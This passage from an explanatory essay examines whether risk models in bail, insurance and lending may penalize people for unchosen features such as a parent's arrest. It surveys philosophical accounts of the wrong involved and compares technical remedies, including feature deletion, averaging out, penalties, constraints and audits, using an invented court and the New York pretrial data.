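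A defender of the principle might reply that a blind person can't drive safely, while most of the 200 would come to court. That difference is real, but it has nothing to do with choice, and it doesn't cover cases where the prediction is less certain. Many licensing authorities suspend a driver's license for some months after an epileptic seizure, although the driver may never have another. Suspending people's licenses because their fathers had epilepsy would seem much worse, partly because a father's epilepsy is a weaker predictor of seizures. But drivers choose neither feature, so lack of choice can't explain the difference.

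These examples still allow a weaker principle, that lack of choice is one reason against a penalty. Road safety could outweigh that reason, and penalizing a convert could be wrong for a different one. We can test this by changing only whether the person chose the feature. Some American risk tools count a spouse's criminal record as well as a parent's. Suppose a wife's arrest raised a defendant's risk by the same ten points, and he had known about it when he married her. If jailing him for her arrest seems almost as bad as jailing another man for his father's, choice makes only a small difference, and the main objection must be something else.

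### Immutability in court

American judges have faced the same counterexamples. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), four Supreme Court justices argued that courts should be as suspicious of laws that classify people by sex as of those that classify them by race. They said that sex is an immutable trait determined by accident of birth, and they quoted the Weber decision's principle that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility. The justices distinguished sex from other unchosen traits, such as low intelligence and physical disability, on the ground that sex often has no bearing on what a person can do.

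The legal scholar John Hart Ely observed in 1980 that this reply leaves little of the immutability theory, because it makes relevance the test. The invented court passes that test, since a parent's arrest does predict missed hearings there.

Religion creates the opposite problem, because people can change it. Some judges have therefore stretched "immutable" to cover traits so important that nobody should have to give them up. This let them protect gay people without deciding whether sexual orientation is inborn. Clarke objects that judges must then rank traits by importance, and that they still end up deciding whom to blame for traits such as obesity. The wider definition also fits a parent's arrest badly, because few people would call the arrest central to who they are, and there is nothing for them to give up.

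Politicians use "immutable" just as loosely. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* quotes a 2014 warning by Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, against basing sentences on "immutable characteristics" such as education level and neighborhood. People can go back to school or move, so Holder probably meant that many defendants have little real control over their education or where they live.

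### A fair chance to stay out of jail

Jorgensen turns that thought into a rule for criminal law, with three conditions for using a feature to make predictions:

1. People can deliberately control the feature.
2. The public knows that officials use it, and roughly how.
3. If using it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the same people get benefits that outweigh them.

The first condition requires a realistic chance of avoiding the feature, so it rules out penalizing people for an unstable family or a poor education as well as for race. The underlying idea is that one person's wrongdoing doesn't weaken another's claim to be free of extra burdens, even if both belong to the same group. The 200 bear such a burden and could have done nothing to avoid it.

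The 100 defendants who have missed a court date but whose parents have no record might make a similar complaint. Seventy of them would come to their hearings if the court released them, but they are in jail because other people with similar records often miss theirs. Jorgensen can answer that these defendants had a chance to keep the earlier date, as long as the court had told them that missing it would count. The best defense of the idea that choice matters seems to be that the 200 lacked a fair opportunity to stay out of jail.

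But the same argument would seem to forbid quarantine, since people often can't avoid infection and their isolation mainly benefits others. Jorgensen is writing only about criminal law, which on this account includes bail, and could say that quarantine doesn't treat anyone as a suspect. Citizens are entitled to have police and courts presume that they obey the law until their own conduct suggests otherwise. That answer works better for predictions of crime than for predictions of missed hearings, because a court that only expects someone to have trouble getting to court isn't obviously accusing him of anything.

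### Being treated as an individual

One of the 200 might object that the court is judging him by his father instead of treating him as an individual. Eidelson (2020) distinguishes two things this could mean. One is that a decision should take more details into account, as when a town tests each dog instead of banning whole breeds. In this sense, the invented court treats people more individually when it asks about their parents, because without that question it gives all 700 people with clean records the same estimate.

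The other meaning concerns respect for people as autonomous, which Eidelson describes as partly the authors of their own lives. This requires a decision-maker to do two things:

- Give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their life.
- Make predictions in a way that leaves room for the person to choose differently in future.

Neither condition rules out using statistics or any particular feature. Penalizing someone for a feature he chose can also violate the first condition, as when an employer rejects an applicant for an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has reformed.

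On this account, how objectionable the court's policy is depends on the weight it gives defendants' own choices. The model does count a clean record, which lowers the estimate for someone with an arrested parent from 40% to 20%. But at the 15% threshold the court jails him either way, so it is hard to say that it gives his record reasonable weight. At a 35% threshold, the court releases everyone with a clean record, and a parent's arrest matters only for people who have missed a court date. Eidelson's account gives less reason to object to that, even though the court would still jail 200 people it would have released if their parents had no record.

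Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that individual treatment always benefits people. Jorgensen, who reports this point, notes that a court that knows more about someone may treat him worse, and that highly personal decisions can conflict with applying the law equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lippert-Rasmussen among those who think equality sometimes requires ignoring differences between people. For example, airport security screens everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon. Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that even apparently personal evidence depends on generalizations. A judge who trusts a defendant because he kept his last three court dates is relying on how people with that record usually behave.

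Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, adds that simple versions of the complaint have absurd results. A five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and looks for someone in a uniform to help her is judging a stranger by apparent group membership, but she isn't wronging anyone. Beeghly thinks that Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen both avoid this problem but that neither gives a complete theory of wrongful stereotyping, so the complaint can be only part of the explanation. In a doctoral dissertation, Lennie (2025) also criticizes existing accounts of wrongful discrimination and proposes one based on infringements of autonomy, understood as social.

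### Adding to an earlier injustice

The penalty may also be wrong because of how the person came to have the feature. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, defends a duty not to take a past injustice, or its effects, as a reason for doing something that increases the harm it did to the victim.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, sets out Hellman's main examples. In one, a state releases prisoners early if they are unlikely to reoffend, and finds that people who were abused as children reoffend more often. If it keeps a man in prison because he was abused, it adds to the harm his abuser did to him. A life insurer does something similar if it charges a woman more because her husband beat her. An entrepreneur who opens a shop near a recently robbed competitor may also add to the harm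 of the robbery, but violates the duty not to compound injustice only if the robbery or its effects were a reason for opening the shop.

More accurate data wouldn't remove this objection. Hellman (2023) points out in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that past injustice can create real differences in people's skills, health and wealth, which a model may then measure correctly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* reports an example in which a lender rejects a woman because of her low income, which results from employers paying women less.

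In the invented court, the duty protects only some of the 200. If police arrested a man's father without good reason and the family suffered for it, jailing the son because of that arrest adds to the injustice. If police rightly arrested the father for robbing a stranger, it is less clear that anyone wronged the son. The father may have wronged him in other ways, such as by neglecting him, but the court's records don't show that. The duty can also protect people whose features result from choices. A defendant might have chosen to skip a hearing because an earlier unlawful arrest had made him distrust the court.

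Eidelson doubts that this is a separate wrong. Suppose the state never asks about child abuse but gives every prisoner a personality test that predicts violence. One prisoner does badly because abuse affected his personality. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, and Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are as badly off, as responsible for their circumstances and as dangerous as he is. The insurer may trouble us because its price seems to express acceptance of domestic violence, or simply because it burdens someone who already has an undeserved disadvantage.

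Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the examples are better explained by a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps together with a duty not to become implicated in injustice. The two views differ on the case of a wealthy woman whose father was once unjustly arrested. If she suffered from the arrest, Hellman's duty still gives the court a reason not to hold it against her, but Lippert-Rasmussen's main duty doesn't if she is otherwise fortunate enough not to be worse off than others.

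Eidelson reports that Hellman maintains the wrong is real and suggests that the two of them may simply have different intuitions. His own proposal concerns the future effects of decisions. When a society's inequalities follow lines such as race, they feed stereotypes and concentrate disadvantage in particular places, which makes everyone there worse off. Decisions that deepen the pattern are therefore objectionable even if every prediction is right and the pattern arose without wrongdoing. This would count against the invented court's rule if it sent more Black defendants to jail. But it could favor strict lending if looser rules would leave many new Black borrowers bankrupt.

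### Good risks who can't prove it

The philosopher David Gray Grant argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble struggle to show that they differ from others in their group. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Eidelson gives a similar explanation of why selecting the people who seem most likely to succeed favors privileged people. Top performers from disadvantaged groups tend to share fewer features with other top performers, so their success is harder to predict.

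In the invented court, nobody with an arrested parent can get an estimate below 20%, however reliable they are, so the court jails all 160 of the people in the second row who would come to court. Excluding the parent's arrest from the decision doesn't fully solve the problem. Even with the 25% threshold, the court jails a larger share of the reliable defendants with an arrested parent than of the other reliable defendants, because it can't identify people who missed an earlier date but would now come.

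Every imperfect test fails some people who are good risks, so the unfairness must come partly from who those people are. The reliable son of a rich embezzler can't prove his reliability to this court either, but he has plenty of other advantages. The complaint also weakens as predictions improve. If a better model could tell the 160 from the 40 who would miss their hearings, the 40 could no longer claim to be good risks. So this theory supports giving defendants more ways to show that they are reliable, such as by submitting proof of steady work. But poor defendants might then have to reveal more of their lives to get the benefit of the doubt.

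Grant has more recently written with Behrends and Basl about what courts owe the people they score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their 2025 work in its discussion of whether statistical information is the right kind of basis for predicting crime, and whether respect requires telling people which factors affected their score. Disclosing those factors to one of the 200 would tell him what he had to overcome, but it wouldn't give him a way to do so.

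### Living with a trait that counts as a cost

Accuracy plays a much smaller part in Moreau's *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*. She uses "deliberative freedom" to mean being able to decide how to live without treating certain of one's traits, or what others assume about them, as drawbacks, and without always having them in mind.

Moreau's example is the Indian sprinter Dutee Chand. International rules barred women whose natural testosterone was above a set level from competing as women unless they lowered it. Chand refused and successfully challenged the rules in 2015. By then, other people's assumptions about her gender were affecting where she lived, how often she phoned her parents and which friends she could see. In another case, a Colorado baker refused to make a wedding cake for two men, Craig and Mullins. A different shop gave them a beautiful cake for free, but they still felt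 wronged. Moreau suggests this was because the refusal had forced them to think about their sexual orientation while buying a cake. (The Supreme Court later sided with the baker on the narrower ground that state officials had been hostile to him.)

Someone with an arrested parent may lose this kind of freedom in the invented court. Suppose two friends with clean records are thinking of going to a protest where police might arrest people for blocking a road. Only one has a father with an arrest record. If both are arrested, he will probably go to jail while his friend goes home that evening. He has to consider his father's record when deciding whether to go, even if police never arrest him.

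This explains why penalizing a religious convert can be wrong, because people may have a right not to be disadvantaged for their religion, whether they chose it or inherited it. It is hard to tell when that right exists. A blind person also has to treat her blindness as a disadvantage when deciding where to live, but she has no right to a driving license. Moreau accepts that people have a right to deliberative freedom only in some circumstances and that other people's interests matter too. She connects this right with respect for people as capable of autonomy, but that doesn't settle whether a county must accept 40 missed hearings to protect it.

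The theory has another problem if the court never tells anyone that it uses parents' arrests. The friend at the protest wouldn't weigh his father's past in his decisions, although that past would be just as likely to put him in jail. The theory needs a different objection to the secret version, and Moreau has one, since she thinks discrimination can also be wrong because it marks people as inferior.

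### Blame for predictable choices

Pundik, in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, objects to something different, which is blaming a person on the strength of a prediction. Suppose prosecutors support a gun charge by showing that illegal guns are common in the defendant's neighborhood. Most people think that a criminal court shouldn't consider this at all, even as a small part of the evidence. Pundik's explanation goes like this:

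1. Drawing a conclusion about one person's conduct from facts about a group assumes that some cause connects the two.
2. If a cause outside his control determined what he did, he didn't act freely.
3. He is to blame only if he acted freely.
4. So using the inference to blame him treats the same act as both free and unfree.

The first step separates useful evidence from coincidence. Maine's divorce rate once closely tracked American margarine consumption, but the two are unconnected, so we can't use either to predict the other in later years.

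Predictions are rarely certain, so Pundik also imagines a man named Stephen, whose skin is marked by exposure to a kind of radiation that makes 80% of people violent. If the radiation made Stephen violent, he isn't to blame, and if it didn't, his exposure gives no reason to think that he attacked anyone. Either way, a court shouldn't use the marks to convict him. But a hospital may use them as a reason to restrain him, because restraint doesn't require blame.

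A court that jails the 200 only to make sure they attend their hearings isn't blaming them, so Pundik's argument doesn't rule out jailing them. It would rule out later using a parent's arrest as evidence that a defendant had deliberately skipped a hearing. The argument also applies to chosen features, since a past burglary can serve as evidence that someone tends to commit burglaries.

Many people will reject the view of free will behind this. Pundik thinks criminal courts' practice fits a view on which free acts have no probability, so that even someone who knew everything could not estimate how likely they are. Pundik accepts that, on this view, drinking coffee every morning may not be a free act. But we praise people whose kindness is predictable, and we don't usually think their kindness is less free for that reason. Pundik could reply that they deserve credit for earlier free choices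 that made them kind. In *Predictive Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2023), Pundik goes further and argues that criminal law should treat people as having unpredictable free will even if they don't. A compatibilist like Roemer has little reason to agree.

### When the prediction is right

*Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, describes an imaginary case that involves neither error nor lack of choice. A bank that sells loan insurance to businesses uses an algorithm to predict applicants' business decisions, and accepts or rejects them accordingly. Frank has made many foolhardy decisions, but the bank accepts him because the algorithm correctly predicts that he won't soon make another. Rita has always been responsible, but the bank rejects her because the algorithm correctly predicts that she is about to do something foolhardy.

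Castro and colleagues use the case to criticize counterfactual fairness, a test that asks whether a person would get the same decision if they belonged to a different demographic group. The bank can pass this test and still violate luck egalitarianism, because Rita is worse off before she has made the bad choice.

The case also challenges the view that predicting from choices is always fair, since the bank penalizes Rita for something she will choose to do. On Eidelson's account of individual treatment, the bank wrongs her if it ignores her responsible record or leaves no room for her to change her mind. Pundik would probably say that if the algorithm really can predict her decision, the decision isn't free in the sense needed for blame. Grant's complaint doesn't apply, because Rita isn't a good risk, and Hellman's applies only if an earlier injustice led to her future mistake.

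Some people may feel that the bank does nothing wrong. Insurers exist to estimate future losses, and the bank's other customers would have to pay for Rita's mistake. But the bank could at least warn her. If she then changed her mind, the prediction would have helped her, and the bank could insure her.

### Agreement without a shared reason

Under most of these explanations, at least some of the 200 have a complaint, but for different reasons. The table also shows what each explanation would imply if the defendants had chosen the feature.

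| What might be wrong | Is jailing the 200 wrong? | What if they had chosen the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| They had no fair chance to avoid the feature | Yes | It might be acceptable if the rule was public |
| The court gives too little weight to their own choices | Yes, since a clean record can't keep them out of jail | Still wrong if the court ignored evidence that they had changed |
| The court adds to an earlier injustice | Only for those whom an injustice harmed | Still objectionable if injustice led to the choice |
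| Reliable people can't show that they are reliable | Yes, for disadvantaged people among the 160 | The same complaint could apply |
| They must treat a trait as a cost | Yes, if they have a right not to | Still wrong for some traits, such as religion |
| The court blames them for conduct it treats as caused | Not if the detention expresses no blame | No difference |

Only the first explanation makes choice central, and it is limited to criminal law. The others can easily allow the licensing office to refuse a blind driver, although Moreau has to explain why the driver has no right to ignore the burden of her blindness. The convert is harder for them, because an employer who rejects him for his religion is taking his choice very seriously and may not be adding to any earlier injustice. Moreau explains his case best. None of these theories can account for the blind driver, the convert and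 the 200 by itself, which is some reason to think there is more than one wrong.

People who agree that the court should release the 200 may therefore want different changes to its rules. If the problem is that defendants couldn't avoid the feature, the court should stop penalizing people for it. If the problem is that reliable defendants can't prove they are reliable, the court might keep the feature but accept more evidence from them. Someone worried about earlier injustice would want to know why police arrested the parents, which a yes or no in the file can't show. Some changes would help with one problem and worsen another. Publishing the formula would meet one of Jorgensen's conditions, but it would also teach everyone with an arrested parent to see that arrest as a disadvantage.

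## How can a limit on unchosen features be built into a model?

Deleting the parent's arrest as a feature and fitting the model again would only partly stop the invented court from penalizing people for it, because the missed court date is a partial proxy for the parent's arrest.

### Deleting the feature

Without information about parents, the court's model assigns a risk of 12.9% to the 700 defendants with clean records and 36.7% to the 300 who have missed a court date, a gap of 23.8 percentage points. But a missed date itself adds only 20 points, whether or not the defendant has an arrested parent. The other 3.8 points appear because the missed date acts as a proxy for a parent's arrest. Two thirds of the defendants who missed a date have an arrested parent, compared with two sevenths of those who didn't. An arrested parent adds 10 points, so this difference adds 10 × (2/3 − 2/7) = 3.8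 points to the gap.

This increase applies to everyone who has missed a court date, including the 100 people whose parents have no record. With a 35% threshold, the court would jail those 100, whose true risk is 30%, because so many of the others who missed a date have arrested parents. Under the full model, the court would have released them. The court technically penalizes nobody for a parent's arrest, since changing the parent's record in one defendant's file wouldn't change his estimate. A designer can therefore follow the rule as written while parents' arrests still affect who goes to jail.

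The leak is small here because the model has only one other feature. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) warns that machine learning models often find features so closely correlated with a forbidden one that they effectively reconstruct it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, expect this problem to grow as models improve and data accumulate. They give genetics as one example. If a father's Huntington's disease predicts a customer's claims, an insurer's model could learn nearly as much from the customer's visits to a support group's website as from the father's diagnosis.

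One response is to delete the proxies too. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) interprets the US genetic nondiscrimination law this way. The law defines genetic information to include family history, genetic counseling, and participation in genetic research, so insurers can't use these as indirect signs of genetic risk.

Deleting proxies can work when a feature has a few obvious ones, but in criminal justice it may leave nothing to predict with. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) found that every input they tested in New York City's pretrial data correlated with race, including the current charge and past convictions. If the invented court deleted everything that correlates with a parent's arrest, it would also have to delete the missed date, and all 1,000 defendants would get the same 20% estimate. The court would then jail all of them at a 15% threshold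 and release all of them at 25%.

### Averaging the feature out

A better method trains the model on the feature it is supposed to ignore. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a version of this method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* and tried it on data from a US program that decides which unemployed people to send to job-search services. Actuaries use a closely related method called discrimination-free insurance pricing, which Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) set out in general form in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*.

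The developer starts by fitting the full model, so that each feature gets credit only for what it adds to the others. When the model makes a prediction, it disregards the person's actual value for the unchosen feature and averages over all the values that feature could take. Let x stand for the features the court may use, d for the one it may not use, and μ(x, d) for the full model's estimate. Then

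deleting the feature gives μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), and

averaging it out gives μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d),

where both sums run over the possible values of d. Only the weights differ. Deletion uses the share of people with an arrested parent among defendants with the same record, which amounts to guessing about a man's parents from his own conduct. Averaging uses the share among all defendants, so his conduct tells the model nothing about his parents.

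In the invented court, 40% of defendants have an arrested parent. Someone with a clean record therefore gets 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, and someone who has missed a date gets 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 40% = 34%. The gap between them is back to 20 points, and the average over all 1,000 defendants is still 20%, the true rate.

| Method | Clean record, parent not arrested | Clean record, parent arrested | Missed a date, parent not arrested | Missed a date, parent arrested |
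|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use both features | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Delete the parent's arrest | 12.9% | 12.9% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Average it out | 14% | 14% | 34% | 34% |
| Delete both features | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Averaging makes the model's estimates less calibrated. An estimate is calibrated for a group if, among members of the group who get an estimate of 14%, about 14% miss their hearing. Averaging makes the estimate 6 points too low for everyone with an arrested parent, whose average estimate is 24% when their true rate is 30%. It makes the estimate 4 points too high for everyone else, whose average estimate is 17.3% when their true rate is 13.3%. Deletion has errors of about the same size, but they are less even. It underestimates people with an arrested parent by 7.1 points if their record is clean and by 3.3 points if it isn't.

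Another advantage of deletion over averaging is that its estimates match the rates at which people miss their hearings. Of the people to whom the deletion model assigns 12.9%, exactly 12.9% miss their hearing. Averaging assigns 14% to 700 people, of whom only 12.9% miss theirs. So a court that compares averaging's estimates with a threshold based on the harm of detention will sometimes make decisions that it would regard as mistakes. With a 35% threshold, averaging releases all 1,000 defendants, including 200 whose risk is 40%. By the court's own values, this is worse than using the full model by the equivalent of 10 missed hearings. With a 13% threshold, averaging jails everybody, while deletion would release 700 people. At 15%, the court's actual threshold, both methods detain the same 300 people.

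The overall average came out right only because a parent's arrest adds the same 10 points to a person's risk whether or not they have missed a date. If it added 20 points for people who have missed a date, the true average would rise to 22%, but averaging with the 40% weight would give 21.2%. An insurer that underestimated its average risk this way would collect too little to pay its claims. Lindholm and colleagues therefore allow other weights, and a weight of about 46% would make the averages match here.

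A more practical objection is that the court has to keep records of parents' arrests to stop holding them against anyone. Lindholm and colleagues reduce this burden with a neural network that needs the sensitive feature for only some of the people in its training data. It takes the permitted features and produces one price for each possible value of the sensitive feature, and the insurer then averages these prices. During training, the network also learns to predict the sensitive feature where it is missing. People fear that such models will do this, but here the prediction helps remove the feature's influence. On synthetic data, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one with complete records, and much more accurate when many records were missing. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* extends the approach to records altered for privacy, and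 *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) handles several protected traits at once.

### What it cost in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested these methods on race, using 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom New York City courts released before trial between 2008 and 2013. With everything else in the model held fixed, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court. When the researchers dropped race from the model, other features accounted for some of that difference. A drunk-driving charge, which is more common among white defendants, now lowered the estimate by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, and ten extra years of age lowered it by 2.8 points instead of 2.6.

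They then simulated a city that releases the half of defendants with the lowest estimates.

| | Race included | Race dropped | Race averaged out | Model fitted to white defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of those released | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Share of those released who miss court | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |

By their rough calculation, averaging race out instead of dropping it would have led to about 3,500 more Black defendants being released over the five years and 76 more missed court appearances. Because the simulation fixes the number of releases, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released. The table also shows that dropping race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 points, and averaging it out added another 0.9.

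These losses of accuracy are tiny, but the models were not very accurate to begin with. Even with race included, the inputs explained only 4.5% of the variation in who missed court. The data also exclude people whom judges kept in jail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Removing a feature as informative as a parent's arrest is in the invented court would reduce accuracy more.

Yang and Dobbie's other proposal, shown in the last column of the table, is to fit the model only to white defendants and apply the resulting weights to everyone. The invented court could fit its model to the 600 people without an arrested parent, which would give 10% for a clean record and 30% for a missed date. Yang and Dobbie suggest this for cases where biased policing has distorted one group's records. But it corrects the weights and leaves the records unchanged. In New York, each earlier failure to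 appear adds 2.8 points in the white-only model and 2.4 in the full one. If some of a Black defendant's recorded failures reflect harsher treatment by officials, the white-only model will give each of them more weight than the full model does.

The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that averaging fails in machine learning. She tested lasso, a regression method that can drop features and the one behind the Allegheny tool, and found that it kept race when trained on some samples of the data and dropped it when trained on others. If the model has dropped race, averaging over race changes nothing, and the proxies still carry its influence. Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can remove each input's correlation with race before the algorithm uses it, though they admit that this needs more work. It may not be enough, because a flexible model can combine inputs that are individually uncorrelated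 with race into a good predictor of race.

### Letting the feature only help

A designer might allow an unchosen feature to improve someone's outcome but never to worsen it. One way to do this is to calculate each defendant's risk twice, once with the parent's record and once with it averaged out, and use the lower figure. That gives the four groups risk scores of 10%, 14%, 30% and 34%.

But this rule can bring the penalty back. With a 12% threshold, the court would release the 500 people at 10% and jail the 200 at 14%, who would have been released if their parents had no record. This happens because the rule lets people benefit from having parents without a record, which is just as unchosen as having a parent with one.

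It also fails when a budget has to balance. The life insurer from earlier has 9,900 customers who cost it $500 a year each and 100 with a sick parent who cost it $2,000 each. If everyone pays the lower of their accurate price and the common price of $515, the insurer is $148,500 short each year. It has to recover that money by raising somebody's price.

The rule works better if only the disadvantaged group may benefit. That group does not benefit in bail decisions, because a parent's arrest never lowers anyone's estimated risk. The feature can help them only in other decisions, such as who gets a ride to court or whether a terrible childhood justifies a shorter sentence.

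In medicine, the version that protects everyone could let a feature add a test but never take one away. In the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, this would test the Asian patients whom a race-blind model wrongly passes over, but it would also keep testing the white patients for whom the test isn't worthwhile.

A court could get a similar effect by keeping the full model and setting a threshold of 15% for most people and 25% for people with an arrested parent. It would then detain only the 300 who have missed a date, just as averaging does at 15%. If the feature were race, American law might treat the two methods very differently. Yang and Dobbie note that courts are suspicious of racial classifications, even those that help a minority, and doubt that separate thresholds would survive a legal challenge. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled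 against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because no Black firefighters would have been immediately eligible for promotion. They believe averaging should be legal because it uses race only to fit the model, not to decide any individual's case. A parent's arrest isn't a protected attribute, so the invented court could probably use either method.

### A price or a prohibition

Instead of banning a feature, a developer can make it expensive. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, choose features to maximize

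accuracy − w × unfairness,

where accuracy is the AUC and the developer sets the weight w. Suppose the invented court counts unfairness as 1 if the model uses the parent's arrest and 0 if it doesn't. The feature adds 0.038 to the AUC, so any weight above 0.038 will exclude it. The court might choose 0.05 and consider the matter closed. But if next year's data make the feature worth 0.06, the program will put it back, and nobody will have decided that penalizing people for their parents had become acceptable.

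The same thing can happen with a charge for each person penalized. Jailing the 200 is worth a net 10 missed hearings to the court, or 0.05 per person, so a charge of 0.1 per person would keep them out of jail. If their risk were 30% instead of 20%, jailing them would be worth 0.15 per person, and the court would jail them despite the charge.

With a side constraint, the developer instead maximizes accuracy among only those models that satisfy the limit, so no gain in accuracy can justify an exception. For any one set of data, a penalty and a constraint may produce the same model, and an auditor who saw only the model couldn't tell which the developer had used. Their results differ when someone retrains the model on new data or applies it to a more serious outcome.

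A penalty can be outweighed, and whether that is good depends on what is at stake. If the feature accurately predicted murder, many people would want the limit overridden, and some believers in side constraints make an exception for disasters. They can add that exception as a separate rule for grave harms. A penalty with a very large weight isn't equivalent, because a large enough gain of any kind, even in punctuality, can outweigh it.

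### Choosing features by approval

All of these methods assume that someone has already decided which features to restrict. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) let the public help decide. Slides presenting the work give the example of an unfair process in which bail is granted based on the criminal history of the defendant's father. This is the closest example to the invented court.

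They define the fairness of a set of features as the share of people who think it fair to use every feature in the set. Its unfairness is 1 minus that share. The program then solves

maximize accuracy(S) subject to unfairness(S) ≤ t,

where S is the set of features and t is the most unfairness that the developer will tolerate. Suppose that 95 of 100 residents approve of using missed court dates and 30 of those 95 also approve of using a parent's arrest. The missed date alone has an unfairness of 0.05, and both features together have 0.70. With t at 0.5, the court would use only the missed date.

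If t is 0, the court can't use even that, because five people object. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues allowed no unfairness, their program selected no features from their COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. As they raised t, it first added the number of prior offenses, which made the model much more accurate, and then details of the current charge, which helped only a little. At 0.55, it dropped features it had already chosen to make room for age, which most people thought unfair but which predicts reoffending well. Accuracy rose sharply again. So raising the limit slightly can lead the program to replace features in the model instead of just adding one.

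Nine features make 512 possible sets, few enough to test them all. The researchers' other dataset, on police stops in New York, had 30 features and more than a billion possible sets, so they used a faster method, which came close to the best answer wherever they could check. It relies on the fact that each new feature tends to add less unfairness than the one before, because the same people often object to both. This is morally a bit strange, because once a model includes a feature that 70 residents reject, adding a second feature that the same 70 reject doesn't increase its measured unfairness.

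The researchers also asked whether a feature would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and they used those answers for features that passed an accuracy test. They tested each feature alone, so a feature that adds almost no accuracy beyond the others, like the disability data in the Allegheny tool, could still pass. A resident who approves of a feature because it improves accuracy might withdraw that approval if they learned that the model would be just as accurate without it.

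In both datasets, the feature sets that people considered fair also produced similar error rates for white and nonwhite people, because the approved features had little to do with race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say this result might not hold for other data. It may not conflict with Yang and Dobbie's finding that every input correlates with race, since with 264,379 cases even a very weak correlation will be statistically significant.

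*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) objects that this method depends on subjective judgments and ignores what the model does with its features. The second objection seems more serious. If residents reject the use of the parent's arrest and the court drops it, the court ends up with the deletion model, which adds an extra 3.8 points for a missed date. To remove those extra points, the court would have to train the model with the feature and then average it out, but nobody asked the residents whether a model may learn from a feature that it then ignores.

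### Which method suits which view?

Someone who thinks people deserve punishment only for their own conduct should want a constraint rather than a penalty term, because a gain in accuracy can't make anyone deserve more punishment. Averaging suits this view better than deletion, since it counts a defendant's missed court date only for what it predicts itself, not as a proxy for unchosen features. If a bad childhood may reduce punishment but never increase it, the designer also needs a rule that stops some features from raising the score. None of these methods resolves the desert theorist's objection to punishing people for predicted crimes at all.

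A consequentialist would normally use every feature and focus on setting the right threshold. They could add a penalty, with an estimated weight, for harms that the formula leaves out, such as a loss of trust in the courts. If defendants respond to incentives, a consequentialist may prefer averaging, because a missed court date then moves everyone from 14% to 34%, whoever their parents are. Both groups would have the same reason to come to court at any threshold.

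Averaging removes only part of the difference that a luck egalitarian would object to. Defendants with an arrested parent still get higher estimates on average, 24% against 17.3%, because more of them have missed a court date. Causal path methods or Roemer's ranks could also remove some of that remaining difference.

A blunter option is statistical parity, which requires the same rate of favorable decisions in each group. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the records used to measure those abilities. They conclude that the justice of the differences between groups can't by itself settle whether parity is right. They give two counterexamples to the rule that parity is right exactly when groups differ because of unjust conditions or faulty records.

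The invented court shows how parity can go wrong. To release 70% of each group, it would have to jail 80 people with clean records and no arrested parent, each with a 10% risk, and release 80 people who each have a 40% risk. In medicine, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that equal rates of diabetes screening would mean testing white patients at a risk of about 1% but Asian patients only above about 2.5%, although the test is worthwhile for anyone above 1.5%. A luck egalitarian who cares about how people's lives go has little reason to want either result.

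### Checking that the limit holds

An auditor can start by changing the parent's record from "arrested" to "not arrested" in one defendant's file and running the model again. If the decision changes, the court is penalizing the defendant for his parent's arrest. But the deletion model passes this test for every defendant, so the auditor also needs a way to detect the extra weight it gives to missed court dates.

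Yang and Dobbie's analysis suggests a way to check whether a model penalizes people indirectly for a parent's arrest. The auditor uses records of who actually missed a hearing to estimate the effect of an earlier missed date, once with the parent's arrest in the regression and once without it. The effect is 20 points with the arrest included and 23.8 without it. If the court's model uses 23.8, it is counting 3.8 points of the arrest's effect through the earlier missed date.

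Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York already expect companies to run related tests. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that Colorado's 2021 law makes insurers responsible for testing their own systems, whereas lending regulators had mostly tested lenders after suspecting a problem. These audits commonly compare prices instead of outcomes. An auditor regresses the price on permitted factors, adds race, and checks whether the weights on the permitted factors change.

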